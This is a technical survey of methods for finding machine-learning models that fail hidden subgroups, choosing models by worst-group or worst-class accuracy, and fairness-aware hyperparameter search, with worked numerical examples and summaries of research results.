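Clustering examples by their features should find some failing groups, because a network's prediction depends only on those features. If two groups in a class had identical features, the network would do equally well on both. A group with more errors must therefore have different features, though perhaps not different enough for an algorithm to separate it.

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) builds on this idea with a method called GEORGE. It trains a standard model, clusters that model's features within each class, and trains a second model with Group DRO, treating the clusters as groups. Ordinary clustering often missed small groups, so GEORGE splits the data into more clusters than seem necessary and discards those that look spurious. It keeps the checkpoint that performs best on its worst cluster.

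On average over four image datasets, GEORGE reduced the error on the worst group by 22%, while group DRO with the true labels reduced it by 51%. The difference was largest on CelebA, where GEORGE raised accuracy on blond men from 40.3% to 53.7%, compared with 89.3% with true labels. GEORGE had put most of the blond men in one cluster, but they made up only about 14% of it. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered features from a different pretrained network instead, accuracy on blond men rose to 87.3%. Those features worked less well on the other three datasets, and a developer without group labels would have trouble choosing which features to use.

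Clusters can also serve as a warning without any retraining. The table shows results for the standard models. The MNIST task is to decide whether a handwritten digit is below 5, with most 8s removed from the data.

| Dataset | Average accuracy | Worst cluster | True worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 76.8% | 63.3% |
| CelebA | 95.7% | 56.7% | 40.3% |
| Altered MNIST | 98.2% | 92.3% | 93.9% |

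Accuracy on the worst cluster was a much better guide to accuracy on the worst group than average accuracy was, but it still understated the failures on Waterbirds and CelebA. Using too many clusters can overstate failures, because some clusters will have low accuracy by chance.

On the fourth dataset, of skin lesions, GEORGE found a group the researchers hadn't originally labelled, benign images containing a coloured patch. About half of the benign images had one, which made them easy to classify. The model's AUC was 0.957 overall and 0.922 without the patched images. In 70% of runs, GEORGE also separated out lesions that had needed a biopsy to diagnose, for which the AUC was 0.875. Retraining on either the clusters or the true labels didn't help with these lesions, so they may simply be harder to classify.

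### Every group above a certain size

Researchers can also measure worst-case performance without identifying any groups. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) proposes training a model for the worst case over all subpopulations of a given size. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) uses the same idea to evaluate existing models.

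The developer chooses some attributes $Z$, such as age and sex, and a minimum share $\alpha$. Let $P$ be the distribution of $Z$ in the data, and let $\mu(Z)$ be the model's average loss on examples with those attributes. A subpopulation $Q$ counts if it makes up at least $\alpha$ of the data, meaning that $P = aQ + (1-a)Q'$ for some $a \ge \alpha$ and some remainder $Q'$. The worst-case performance is

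$$W_\alpha = \sup_{Q}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim Q}[\mu(Z)]$$

This looks hard to calculate, since there are infinitely many subpopulations. But it is just the average of $\mu(Z)$ over the worst $\alpha$ of the data (if a group straddles the cutoff, only part of it counts). Here is an invented example, with the error rate as the loss:

| Patients | Share of data | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Younger men | 40% | 4% |
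| Younger women | 10% | 20% |
| Older men | 10% | 18% |
| Older women | 40% | 5% |

The overall error rate is 7.4%. It is 6.8% for men and 8.0% for women, and 7.2% for younger patients and 7.6% for older ones, so checking sex and age separately reveals little. With $\alpha$ = 20%, the worst subpopulation is younger women and older men together, with an error rate of 19%.

When examples have many attributes, few share the same combination of values. Li and colleagues therefore train a second model to predict the first model's loss from the attributes, then correct for errors in those predictions.

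They tried this on four models that classify land use from satellite images. All four were 59% to 61% accurate on images from before 2014. CLIP WiSE-FT had the best worst-case loss, although another model had a better average loss. On images from 2016 to 2018, CLIP WiSE-FT was the most accurate, at 56% compared with 51% to 53% for the others, and it also did best on images from Africa. This is encouraging, but it is one comparison of four models, and the researchers included CLIP WiSE-FT because earlier work had found it robust.

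The measure becomes too pessimistic when $Z$ is too detailed. If $Z$ identifies every image and its label, the "worst subpopulation" can contain all the model's mistakes. A model with a 7.4% error rate would then have a 37% error rate on the worst 20% of the data. This is the arithmetic limit from the first section, which depends only on the average and the group's share. Two models with the same average accuracy would therefore get the same result, however much their accuracy varied across real groups, so the measure couldn't be used to choose between them. A graded loss can still distinguish the models, but the worst subpopulation may then consist mostly of mislabelled or ambiguous examples.

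Large gaps in error can appear even with realistic attributes. When Li and colleagues used all the recorded attributes of patients taking the blood thinner warfarin, the error in predicting the right dose for the worst 5% was up to six times the average. Some of those patients may need doses that no model could predict from the data.

### Predicting the missing attributes

Sometimes a developer knows which attributes matter but has them recorded for only a few patients. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this situation called CAPRA. It predicts attributes such as age, sex and image quality from each image, and uses a small labelled set to correct the predicted probabilities. It then gives most weight to attributes that it can predict reliably and that are associated with large differences in performance. On photographs of the retina, labelling between 2%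 and 5% of the data gave most of the benefit.

The researchers added CAPRA to five training methods on three medical datasets. Worst-group accuracy improved in 14 of the 15 combinations, though several gains were no larger than the reported uncertainty. In the other, CAPRA lowered the DFR method's worst-group accuracy on chest X-rays from 77.7% to 74.5%. DFR without CAPRA was the best method on that dataset.

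CAPRA's groups are less reliable for estimating the size of a disparity. On retinal photographs, they matched the recorded values of the most important attribute for 83.3% of images, but gave a performance gap of 19.0 points, compared with 4.9 for the recorded groups. On skin lesions, the gap was 10.8 points with CAPRA's groups and 33.4 with the recorded ones. CAPRA also covers only attributes that someone has named, so it would have missed the drain problem unless a developer had already thought of drains.

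### Do the groups mean anything to people?

Bissoto and colleagues tested automatic group discovery on a classifier that detects enlarged hearts, using a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays. They formed 15 groups on validation data with a simplified version of Domino, a method that clusters images by their features and the classifier's predictions. On test data, the classifier's accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across these groups, compared with 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded attributes such as age and sex.

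The 61% group is a less important finding than it seems. Domino used the classifier's predictions to form groups, so it put together images that the classifier had flagged as enlarged hearts. In this group, the classifier flagged about 98% of the images with enlarged hearts and 98% of those without, so its accuracy matched the share of images with enlarged hearts, which was 61%. Without this group, the lowest accuracy is 76%, not far below the 80% found using recorded attributes.

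The group with 76% accuracy contained many patients with pacemakers, and the devices may have misled the classifier. Retraining to improve on that group raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on images with and without the condition) for pacemaker patients from 70.0% to 73.2%. But the test used at most 200 images of such patients, so the gain could be due to chance. For 7 of the 15 groups, the researchers couldn't fully explain what the images had in common.

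*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) tested a method by adding artificial hospital tags and bright lines to X-rays. The method found groups whose accuracies matched those of the planted groups, but real hidden groups are likely to be subtler and harder to find. Researchers also tend to score new methods by how well they recover known groups, as *CB-SLICE* (2026) does. Such scores don't show whether people can learn anything true from unknown groups.

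Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested that in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* Fifteen computer science students looked at groups of 20 photographs in which a model often failed to detect an object, such as broccoli or a train, and described where they thought the model did badly ("broccoli on pizza", for instance). The researchers then found new photographs that matched each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 points below its overall accuracy for that object.

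| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. For about 75% of the groups that the two algorithms found, at least one of the three students who saw the group described it differently from the others. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of the algorithms' groups, so a close fit was almost no evidence that a description was correct.

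Algorithms that search for failing groups look for errors, so they may collect the few snowy photographs that a model got wrong and leave out the many that it got right. Someone who sees only the errors will conclude that the model performs poorly on snowy photographs. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore recommends treating discovered groups as hypotheses and testing each one on all the examples that fit its description.

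### Groups that look bad by chance

As a developer examines more groups, the worst one will look worse, even if the model is equally accurate on all of them. Suppose a developer checks 1,000 separate groups of 50 examples each, and the model is 90% accurate on every group. The worst group would probably score about 75%, with 12 or 13 errors instead of the expected 5. On new examples from that group, accuracy would return to about 90%.

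Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, examined a language model's answers to 115 questions about long documents. Of the 34 question properties they tested, one looked particularly important because the model's error rate was 36 percentage points lower on questions that had it. On questions they had set aside, the difference was only 5 points. A search algorithm also found groups in this benchmark with error rates of 85% to 93%, but none of the properties they tested passed their checks.

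The JANUS procedure looks for differences in one part of the data and shuffles the property labels to estimate how large a difference can arise by chance. It then requires a difference of at least 10 points in the same direction on the rest of the data. A standard correction for multiple tests, followed by the same final check, gave the same results, so checking on new data matters more than which procedure is used.

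A fair comparison should also account for the mix of positive and negative cases in a group. *SubROC* (2025) compares each discovered group with 1,000 random groups of the same size and share of positive cases. By that standard, the group of chest X-rays with 61% accuracy is much less unusual, because a random group with the same share of enlarged hearts would have an accuracy of about 65%, given the classifier's overall error rates.

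These precautions make real failures harder to detect. *meval* (2025) warns that correcting for every possible comparison between subgroups can hide differences that matter. In simulations by Repantis and colleagues with 115 to 160 examples, JANUS confirmed a true 10-point difference less than 4% of the time. The difference had to be about 36 to 47 points for JANUS to confirm it 80% of the time, even though the affected group made up half the data. A difference in a rare group would be harder to confirm, so a developer who suspects that such a group is failing will usually need to collect more examples from it.

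## What should replace average accuracy as the rule for choosing a model?

A developer who suspects that a model is failing some group can score the candidates on one of several alternatives to average accuracy. Which one works best depends mainly on how many groups there are, how many validation examples each group has, and whether those examples have group labels.

### Five ways to score the same models

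Suppose a validation set contains 900 healthy patients and 100 sick ones, and a search turns up two configurations. The numbers are invented.

| Group | Patients | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy men | 450 | 96% | 86% |
| Healthy women | 450 | 94% | 84% |
| Sick men | 60 | 80% | 90% |
| Sick women | 40 | 60% | 80% |

Here are five rules for choosing between them:

| Rule | Definition | Labels needed | A | B |
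|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Share of all patients classified correctly | Class | 92.7% | 85.1% |
| Balanced accuracy | Mean of the accuracies on each class | Class | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Worst-class accuracy | Lowest accuracy on any class | Class | 72% | 85% |
| Worst-group accuracy | Lowest accuracy on any group | Class and group | 60% | 80% |
| Mean of the worst few groups (here two) | Mean of the lowest group accuracies | Class and group | 70% | 82% |

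The developer already has the class labels (healthy or sick), because they are what the model predicts. The last two rules also require each validation patient's sex. A developer would choose A by average accuracy and B by any of the other rules. B finds 14 more sick patients but raises 90 more false alarms, so it isn't obviously the better model.

### How much the rule matters

Yang and colleagues made the largest comparison of these rules, as part of a benchmark for which they trained over 10,000 models. They used each rule to decide when to stop training, based on validation scores recorded during training, and compared the chosen checkpoint's worst-group accuracy on test data with that of the best possible choice. The table shows how many points each rule lost on six datasets. The second column is calculated from their measure of class imbalance.

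| Dataset | Larger class | Average accuracy | AUC | Balanced accuracy | Worst-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 90% | 30.9 | 10.4 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| MIMICNotes (deaths in hospital) | 90% | 19.9 | 10.0 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| CelebA (blond hair) | 85% | 18.6 | 12.2 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 83% | 13.7 | 8.2 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 60% | 5.1 | 6.6 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
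| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 57% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Mean | | 15.0 | 8.4 | 2.7 | 1.8 |

Stopping training based on average accuracy gave worst-group accuracy 15.0 points lower than the best possible choice of stopping point. Stopping based on worst-class accuracy reduced that gap to 1.8 points without using any group labels. The best possible choice is made using the test data, so even a rule with perfect group labels would lose something.

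The loss from choosing models by average accuracy ranged from 30.9 points on CheXpert to 1.9 on MetaShift, and it closely tracked class imbalance. When classes are very unequal, the rarer class usually contains the worst group but counts for little in the average. Average accuracy was almost as good as any other rule when the classes were nearly equal.

Average accuracy did somewhat worse on these six datasets than on all 12, where choosing by it lost 10.2 points and choosing by worst-class accuracy lost 2.4. The losses also varied a lot between models. On CheXpert, the mean loss from choosing by average accuracy was 30.9 points with a standard deviation of 24.9, so the rule worked very badly for some models but tolerably for others.

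These figures are for choosing when to stop, and the effect could be larger or smaller when choosing between configurations. In a separate comparison that covered model selection more broadly, Yang and colleagues selected models without group labels, using worst-class accuracy. Worst-group accuracy was on average less than 2% lower than when they selected by worst-group accuracy itself.

### When classes can stand in for groups

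A class's accuracy is the weighted average of the accuracies of the groups within it, so worst-class accuracy is never lower than worst-group accuracy. It is a good proxy for worst-group accuracy when the worst group does badly because its whole class does. This seems to be true of CheXpert, where sampling the two classes equally during training, without any information about race or sex, raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 74.3%.

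Worst-class accuracy is a weaker proxy when the failing group is a small part of its class. Blond men make up about 6% of the blond people in CelebA's training data. If the validation data has the same proportions, a model could get every blond man wrong and still score about 94% on the blond class. CelebA is also the dataset in the table where choosing models by worst-class accuracy led to the largest drop in accuracy.

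Worst-class accuracy can fail as a proxy for worst-group accuracy when groups cut across classes. Yang and colleagues built a dataset called CXRMultisite in which 90% of the patients with pneumonia come from one hospital and 90% of the healthy patients come from another. A model that only recognised the hospital would score about 90% on both classes, but would be wrong about every pneumonia patient from the second hospital. On this dataset, choosing models by worst-class accuracy lost 6.9 points, only slightly less than the 8.2 lost by choosing them by average accuracy. A dialect whose speakers appear equally in every class would cause the same problem, because poor accuracy on that dialect would lower each class's score only slightly.

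Rules that use neither classes nor groups can seriously harm worst-group accuracy. In an experiment in *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), the researchers chose one training setting from a short list without using group labels. For all five random seeds, this gave the same choice as minimising ordinary validation loss. Compared with continuing ordinary training, average accuracy rose by 2.1 points and worst-group accuracy fell by 12.6 points (95% interval 3.7 to 21.6). The paper concludes that anyone aiming for high worst-group accuracy needs group labels or a proxy they can justify.

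### Small groups and lucky winners

Group labels don't help much if there are too few examples to measure a group's accuracy. Suppose a developer tries 50 configurations, all of which are truly 70% accurate on a group with 50 validation examples. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/50}$, or about 6.5 points. The highest of 50 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the best configuration would appear to be about

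$$70\% + 2.25 \times 6.5 \approx 85\%$$

accurate. In practice, the configurations make many of the same mistakes on the same examples, which reduces the effect. If the noise shrank as much as Jordan found for CIFAR-10, the winner would appear to be about 79% accurate.

If the configurations really are equal, picking a lucky one only gives the developer a false impression. Luck does more harm when they differ, because the developer may pick the worse one. With 50 examples and independent errors, a configuration that is 70% accurate on the group has about a 29% chance of outscoring one that is 75% accurate, ignoring ties. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 430 examples, or perhaps 170 if the errors overlap as they did on CIFAR-10. A long search on a small group also risks overtuning, in which a better validation score leads to a worse model.

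Average accuracy is much less noisy than worst-group accuracy because it uses every example, so with little data it can be the better guide even for someone who cares only about the worst group. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) found this in experiments with methods that try to perform well on many groups at once. Tuning for the worst group's loss improved that loss when there was plenty of data, but it was unreliable with small samples, and tuning for the overall loss then often worked better. Liu and colleagues, however, tuned Just Train Twice successfully with about 120 Waterbirds validation images, probably because the differences between configurations on that dataset are so large.

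### Averaging the worst few groups

With many groups, the lowest accuracy is partly bad luck, so a different group may come last for each configuration for no real reason.

*Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) proposed averaging the accuracies of the few worst groups instead. It tested this on images altered to give each one a visual style, such as clouds or Chinese art. In the training data, each class appeared mostly in one style and rarely in the others. Each combination of class and style was a group, so eight classes and eight styles made 64 groups.

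For each rule, they searched 50 configurations, training with group subsampling. They then trained the winning configuration on ten selections of classes and styles, with five seeds each. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the test set, averaged here over their six datasets.

| Groups | Chosen by average accuracy | Chosen by worst group | Chosen by mean of three worst groups |
|---|---|---|---|
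| 4 | 62.3% | 63.9% | 64.1% |
| 16 | 65.9% | 64.6% | 66.4% |
| 64 | 43.8% | 43.3% | 47.3% |

With 64 groups, choosing models by their mean accuracy on the three worst groups, rather than their accuracy on the single worst, gave higher worst-group accuracy on five of the six datasets. The difference was clearly larger than the reported uncertainty on only two, birds (94.2% against 84.2%) and plants (66.9% against 59.5%). With 16 groups the results were mixed, and with four there was little difference.

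Average accuracy also did slightly better than worst-group accuracy with 64 groups, and beat it on four of the six datasets. These results don't justify the usual practice, because the validation sets had equal numbers of images from every group, so average accuracy weighted rare and common groups equally. On ordinary validation data, a developer would need group labels to weight them this way.

Mussard and colleagues think worst-group accuracy worked badly as a selection rule partly because it guided the search poorly. They used Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier scores to decide which configurations to try next. On the hardest dataset, which contains textures, worst-group accuracy on the test set was 4% to 7% whichever selection rule they used. If most configurations also score close to zero on validation data, those scores give the search almost no guidance. Random search wouldn't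 have that problem, but the final choice would still be noisy.

Evidence from less artificial datasets also suggests that more groups make selection harder. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, trained over 5,000 models on five image datasets. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy was at most about 5 points on datasets with four groups, nearly 10 with eight and 18 with sixteen. They attribute the increase mainly to the difficulty of finding hyperparameters that suit every struggling group. But, as they acknowledge, the datasets differed in many other ways. The lowest accuracy also tends to fall as the number of groups rises, even if selection is no harder.

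### What a higher worst-group accuracy can cost

Worst-group accuracy depends only on the lowest-scoring group. A developer who followed it strictly would choose a model with 60% accuracy on every group over one with 59% on one group and 95% on all the others. Few people would want that choice, especially if the one-point difference were noise.

It is also a poor measure of false alarms. In the example with 1,000 patients, model A flags 117 people as sick, 72 of whom are sick, for a precision of 62%. Model B flags 221 and is correct for 86, for a precision of 39%. B may still be the better choice if a false alarm leads only to a quick second test, but not if it leads to surgery.

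Yang and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision, the lowest precision on any class, and called the tradeoff fundamental. Their results suggest that the tradeoff isn't universal. Across the 19 methods they report for Waterbirds with group labels available, the two measures were positively correlated, at about 0.8. Standard training had a worst-group accuracy of 69.1% and a worst-case precision of 60.7%, while the method with the best worst-group accuracy reached 91.0% and 77.5%.

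The difference probably depends on how a model improves. A model that stops relying on the background gets better at telling waterbirds from landbirds, which helps both measures. A model can also raise its accuracy on a rare class by predicting that class more often, but it will also raise more false alarms. A developer can get the same effect by moving the same model's threshold. Adjusting the threshold afterwards might therefore recover some of the 30.9 points that average accuracy lost on CheXpert, though Yang and colleagues don't report testing this.

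A developer could set a minimum precision and choose the configuration with the highest worst-group accuracy among those that meet it, or optimize for several goals at once.

### The price of group labels

Group labels for validation data can take a lot of work to collect, even when the training method doesn't use any. Finding $n$ examples of a group that makes up a share $w$ of the data means checking about $n/w$ examples. If the group is 1% of the data, finding 50 examples means checking about 5,000, and finding 430 means checking about 43,000.

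Research benchmarks often obscure how much work it takes to collect minority examples for validation. SpuCoAnimals, a dataset that Joshi and colleagues made from ImageNet, has about 500 minority images per class for training and another 260 or so for validation. Only one in 21 of a class's training images is from the minority, so a developer collecting validation images from a similar mix would have to check about 5,500 per class to find that many. The developer might do better to use some of the new minority images for training.

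The labels are valuable, however. Joshi and colleagues report that poor selection can lower worst-group accuracy by over 70%, even when all hyperparameters come from carefully chosen ranges. For methods that guess the groups first, they also cut the computing time for selection by a factor of about 100 by checking the quality of the guessed groups directly instead of training a final model for every setting. This does not reduce the amount of labelling needed.

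Another option is to select models using the estimated groups. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) show recent practice on spreadsheet-like data, such as census records, in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*. Methods designed to protect groups generally used worst-group validation accuracy, calculated on true groups where labels were available and on estimated groups otherwise. Ordinary methods used average accuracy or log loss. For their own method, they estimated groups by clustering, much as GEORGE does, and always ended up with two clusters per class.

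Kim and colleagues' method averaged 72.6% worst-group accuracy over five datasets without any true group labels, compared with 46.0% for XGBoost. But the methods differed in both training and selection, and XGBoost's settings were chosen for the best log loss, so we can't tell how much of the advantage came from the selection rule. Using estimated groups for selection also doesn't guarantee success, since two other methods that did so averaged only about 52%.

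Even a complete set of labels covers only the groups that someone thought to label. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) separates cases where developers know all, some or none of the groups that will matter in use. It selects models by worst-group accuracy over every subgroup only when all of them are known, and reports that methods using group information can be preferable in that case. Knowing every group is difficult because important ones can go unrecorded, like the patients without chest drains.

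### Choosing a rule

The sizes in this table are rough. They come from the calculations above, which assume that a difference of about 5 points matters.

| Situation | Reasonable rule |
|---|---|
| No group labels, very unequal classes | Worst-class or balanced accuracy |
| No group labels, roughly equal classes | Worst-class accuracy, with a separate check on groups found by clustering |
| A few groups with several hundred labelled validation examples each | Worst-group accuracy |
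| A few groups with 50 to 100 examples each | A shortlist by balanced accuracy, then worst-group accuracy |
| Dozens of groups | Mean of the three or more worst groups, or mean of all groups with equal weight |
| Only some of the important groups labelled | The lower of worst-class accuracy and worst-group accuracy on the labelled groups |

A shortlist reduces the effect of luck because fewer configurations are compared. If all the configurations are truly 70% accurate on a group of 50 examples, the best of five will appear to be about 78% accurate, and the best of fifty about 85%. But the shortlist shouldn't be too strict, since a configuration that does well on a rare group may have a somewhat lower overall score. When two finalists differ by less than the noise on the smallest group, labelling more examples from that group is likely to help more than changing the rule.

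## How should the search for a model be run and reported?

Even a good selection rule can only choose among the models the search produced. If the search focuses only on configurations with high average accuracy, it may miss one that works well for a small group. Developers can avoid this by also using subgroup performance to guide the search. They also need to record which configurations they tried, because the smallest disparity among hundreds of models is partly due to luck.

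### Three ways to search for two things at once

Suppose a developer wants high accuracy and a small TPR disparity, and has tried four configurations. In this invented example, the last two columns show a weighted score, $\alpha$ × accuracy + $(1-\alpha)$ × (100 − disparity).

| Configuration | Accuracy | TPR disparity | Score with α = 0.5 | Score with α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 12 points | 90.0 | 91.2 |
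| B | 90% | 8 points | 91.0 | 90.4 |
| C | 88% | 2 points | 93.0 | 90.0 |
| D | 89% | 9 points | 90.0 | 89.4 |

The developer could set a constraint, such as a maximum disparity, and take the most accurate configuration that meets it. A limit of 10 points gives B, and a limit of 5 gives C. The developer could instead maximise the weighted score, which gives C when α is 0.5 and A when it is 0.8. Or the search could return the Pareto front, the set of configurations that no other configuration beats on both measures, and a person could choose from it. The front contains A, B and C, but not D, because B is more accurate and has a smaller disparity.

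Choosing a model by a weighted score can exclude a good compromise. Model B ranks below A when the weight α is above 0.67 and below C when α is below 0.75, so B does not rank first at any weight.

The three approaches can also be combined. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) describes a search that tunes a model separately for each of several weights, finds the Pareto front among the best configurations, and applies a limit on prediction error. It then retrains the chosen configuration and evaluates it once on test data.

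### A weighted search, step by step

Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2020), in *A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization*, introduced a weighted search called Fairband. It builds on Hyperband, a popular method that saves computing time by dropping poor configurations early. In their experiments, the first round went like this:

1. Draw 81 random configurations and train each one on 1.2% of the training data.
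2. Score each model on validation data by $\alpha a + (1-\alpha) f$, where $a$ is its predictive accuracy and $f$ its fairness, both between 0 and 1.
3. Keep the best 27 and train them on 3.7% of the data.
4. Continue with the best 9, then 3, then 1, using about three times as much data at each step, until the last one trains on all of it.

A configuration that does badly on 1.2% of the data might do well on all of it, so Fairband runs four more rounds that start with fewer configurations and more data. Altogether it tries 143 configurations and trains 206 models. With α set to 1, Fairband is the same as Hyperband.

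Fairband can also set α automatically, using the average fairness $\bar f$ and average accuracy $\bar a$ of the current models:

$$\alpha = 0.5(\bar f - \bar a) + 0.5$$

If accuracy averages 0.8 and fairness 0.4, α is 0.3 and fairness gets 70% of the weight. This directs the search towards improving whichever measure is lower, but it doesn't account for how much harm each kind of error does.

Cruz and colleagues tested Fairband on four tasks, searching over five types of model. "Accuracy" meant precision for three of the tasks and the share of frauds caught for the fraud task. Fairness measured how close the groups' true positive rates were in the first two tasks and how close their false positive rates were in the other two, with 100 meaning equal. The table shows accuracy and then fairness on test data, averaged over 15 runs.

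| Task | Hyperband | Random search with a balanced final choice | Fairband with automatic α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding school projects that may miss their funding | 53.4, 34.7 | 50.4, 82.2 | 50.0, 87.3 |
| Directing aid to people on low incomes | 99.4, 53.3 | 90.5, 83.4 | 90.1, 93.9 |
| Predicting reoffending | 82.6, 24.1 | 74.8, 40.7 | 79.2, 41.6 |
| Detecting fraudulent bank account applications | 69.0, 43.9 | 63.8, 66.6 | 62.6, 74.9 |

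Compared with Hyperband, Fairband raised fairness by 92.9% and lowered accuracy by 7.3% on average. The 7.3% figure can understate the increase in errors. On the aid task, precision fell from 99.4% to 90.1%, so the share of selected people who didn't qualify rose from 0.6% to 9.9%.

Most of the improvement didn't require a special search. The middle column comes from ordinary random search that gave accuracy and fairness equal weight only when choosing the final model. The chosen models' fairness averaged 68.2 across the four tasks, compared with 38.5 when the final choice used accuracy alone and 74.4 for Fairband. A developer who already runs random searches could therefore get about four fifths of the gain by measuring subgroup results and weighing fairness equally with accuracy in the final choice.

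### Searching under a constraint

Perrone, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Bayesian Optimization*, put the disparity into a constraint instead. Their method, FairBO, uses the results so far to fit two statistical models, one that predicts a configuration's error and one that predicts its disparity. It then tries the configuration with the highest value of

$$\text{expected improvement} \times P(\text{disparity} \le \varepsilon)$$

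where $\varepsilon$ is the largest disparity allowed. A configuration with an expected improvement of 1 point and a 20% chance of meeting the limit scores 0.2. One with an expected improvement of 0.4 points and a 90% chance scores 0.36, so FairBO would try it first. Until it has found a configuration that meets the limit, FairBO considers only the probability.

Perrone and colleagues tuned random forests to predict income from census data, allowing a difference of at most 5 percentage points between the shares of men and women who received a positive prediction. Their method, FairBO, reached its best result within that limit five times faster than random search. In one example run, ordinary Bayesian optimisation kept trying accurate configurations, but none met the limit. Random search found one that did, but it was no more accurate than predicting the majority class for everyone (about 76.3%).

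A model that gives everyone the same prediction satisfies this constraint on disparity perfectly. Extreme regularisation produces such a model, and the hyperparameters that control regularisation tended to have the most influence on the disparity. A small disparity therefore means little unless the model is also accurate.

FairBO also did well against specialised methods. With linear models and a limit of 10 points, its error rates on three datasets were 17.5%, 19.6% and 30.7%, compared with 16.4%, 18.5% and 28.5% for the best method that built the constraint into training. These are validation errors for the best models from 100 trials, so they are probably all somewhat too low.

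Perrone and colleagues prefer a constraint when a law or policy sets the limit, because the search doesn't waste time on models nobody could use. Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Fairness be Automated?*, see more value in the whole Pareto front, since a sensible limit is hard to set in advance and a constraint can hide a better tradeoff. In the example with four configurations, a limit of 7 points selects C, and the developer never learns that allowing one more point of disparity would raise accuracy by two points. If the limit changes later, a developer with the whole front can often choose another model without a new search. Unless the limit is fixed, the front seems worth the extra computing time.

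### What a fairness metric can miss

All these searches depend on a metric, and a model can score well on it without helping anyone. Weerts and colleagues point out that a developer can equalise false positive rates by raising the rate for the better-off group. An employer could similarly invite equal shares of men and women to interview by choosing the least qualified women, few of whom would get the job.

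Fairness metrics can also conflict. When groups differ in how common the outcome is, a model generally can't satisfy all the main definitions of group fairness at once. *A Human-in-the-Loop Fairness-Aware Model Selection Framework* (Robertson, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a university that equalises admission rates by accepting underqualified students from a disadvantaged group. If those students fail, their results may reinforce the prejudice the policy was meant to counter. The framework's search treats several fairness metrics as separate goals, so people can see such conflicts before choosing a model.

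Weerts and colleagues conclude that fairness can't be automated. Someone has to decide which groups matter, which errors do the most harm and how much accuracy to give up. They also warn that people may trust a model more because an automated system recommended it. Sometimes the best remedy is outside the model, such as changing the consequence of a false positive from jail to community service.

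In *Exploring the impact of fairness-aware criteria in AutoML*, Simões and Correia (2026) used a genetic algorithm to search over entire procedures, from data selection to model tuning. They weighted predictive performance at 0.8 and the average of three fairness metrics at 0.2. They included the true positive rate in the performance score because the search could otherwise achieve "fairness" by giving everyone a negative prediction. In 30 runs on each of three datasets, fairness improved by 14.5% and performance fell by 9.4%, compared with a search for performance alone.

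It's hard to tell who benefited, because the metrics compare the best and worst results across combinations of attributes such as age, race and sex, and some of those groups are tiny. In a dataset of 30,000 credit card customers, the smallest group has fewer than 15 people. Each test set holds a fifth of the data, so two or three people could determine the size of the gap.

The evidence for these searches is also narrow. Weerts and colleagues found that researchers typically evaluate them on one to four datasets, often the same ones, and nearly always use tabular data. They knew of only one study that used images, the face recognition study *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*. It found that searching over architectures and hyperparameters could give better combinations of accuracy and fairness than existing methods for reducing bias. That is encouraging for chest X-rays, but the result may not apply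 to them.

### Equally accurate models with smaller disparities

Developers can sometimes reduce a disparity between subgroups without giving up any accuracy. Model multiplicity means that many models have nearly the same average accuracy but different individual predictions or subgroup errors, as the 50 X-ray classifiers did. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that when a model has a large disparity, an equally accurate model with a smaller one almost always exists, but developers are unlikely to find it unless they look.

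Black and colleagues' argument concerns the US doctrine of disparate impact, under which a practice can be unlawful because of its effects, even if nobody intended to discriminate. As they describe the law in 2024, a company could defend a practice by showing a business need, but could still lose if the person suing identified an alternative that met the same need with less disparity. They propose that the law should require the company to search for such alternatives, since it has the data and already compares many models.

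Their main example is Upstart, which uses machine learning to assess loan applicants and agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model. The model approved Black applicants at a significantly lower rate than white applicants. The monitor tried different sets of input features and hyperparameters, and counted an alternative as equally good if its performance fell within the uncertainty of the original's. Several alternatives with smaller disparities met this standard. Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's approach, saying it would unacceptably reduce accuracy. Developers should therefore define "equally accurate" before the search, when nobody knows which model the definition will favour.

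A smaller disparity in this legal sense usually means more similar approval rates, but that doesn't guarantee more similar accuracy. A lender could equalise approval rates and still reject a much larger share of reliable borrowers in one group than in another.

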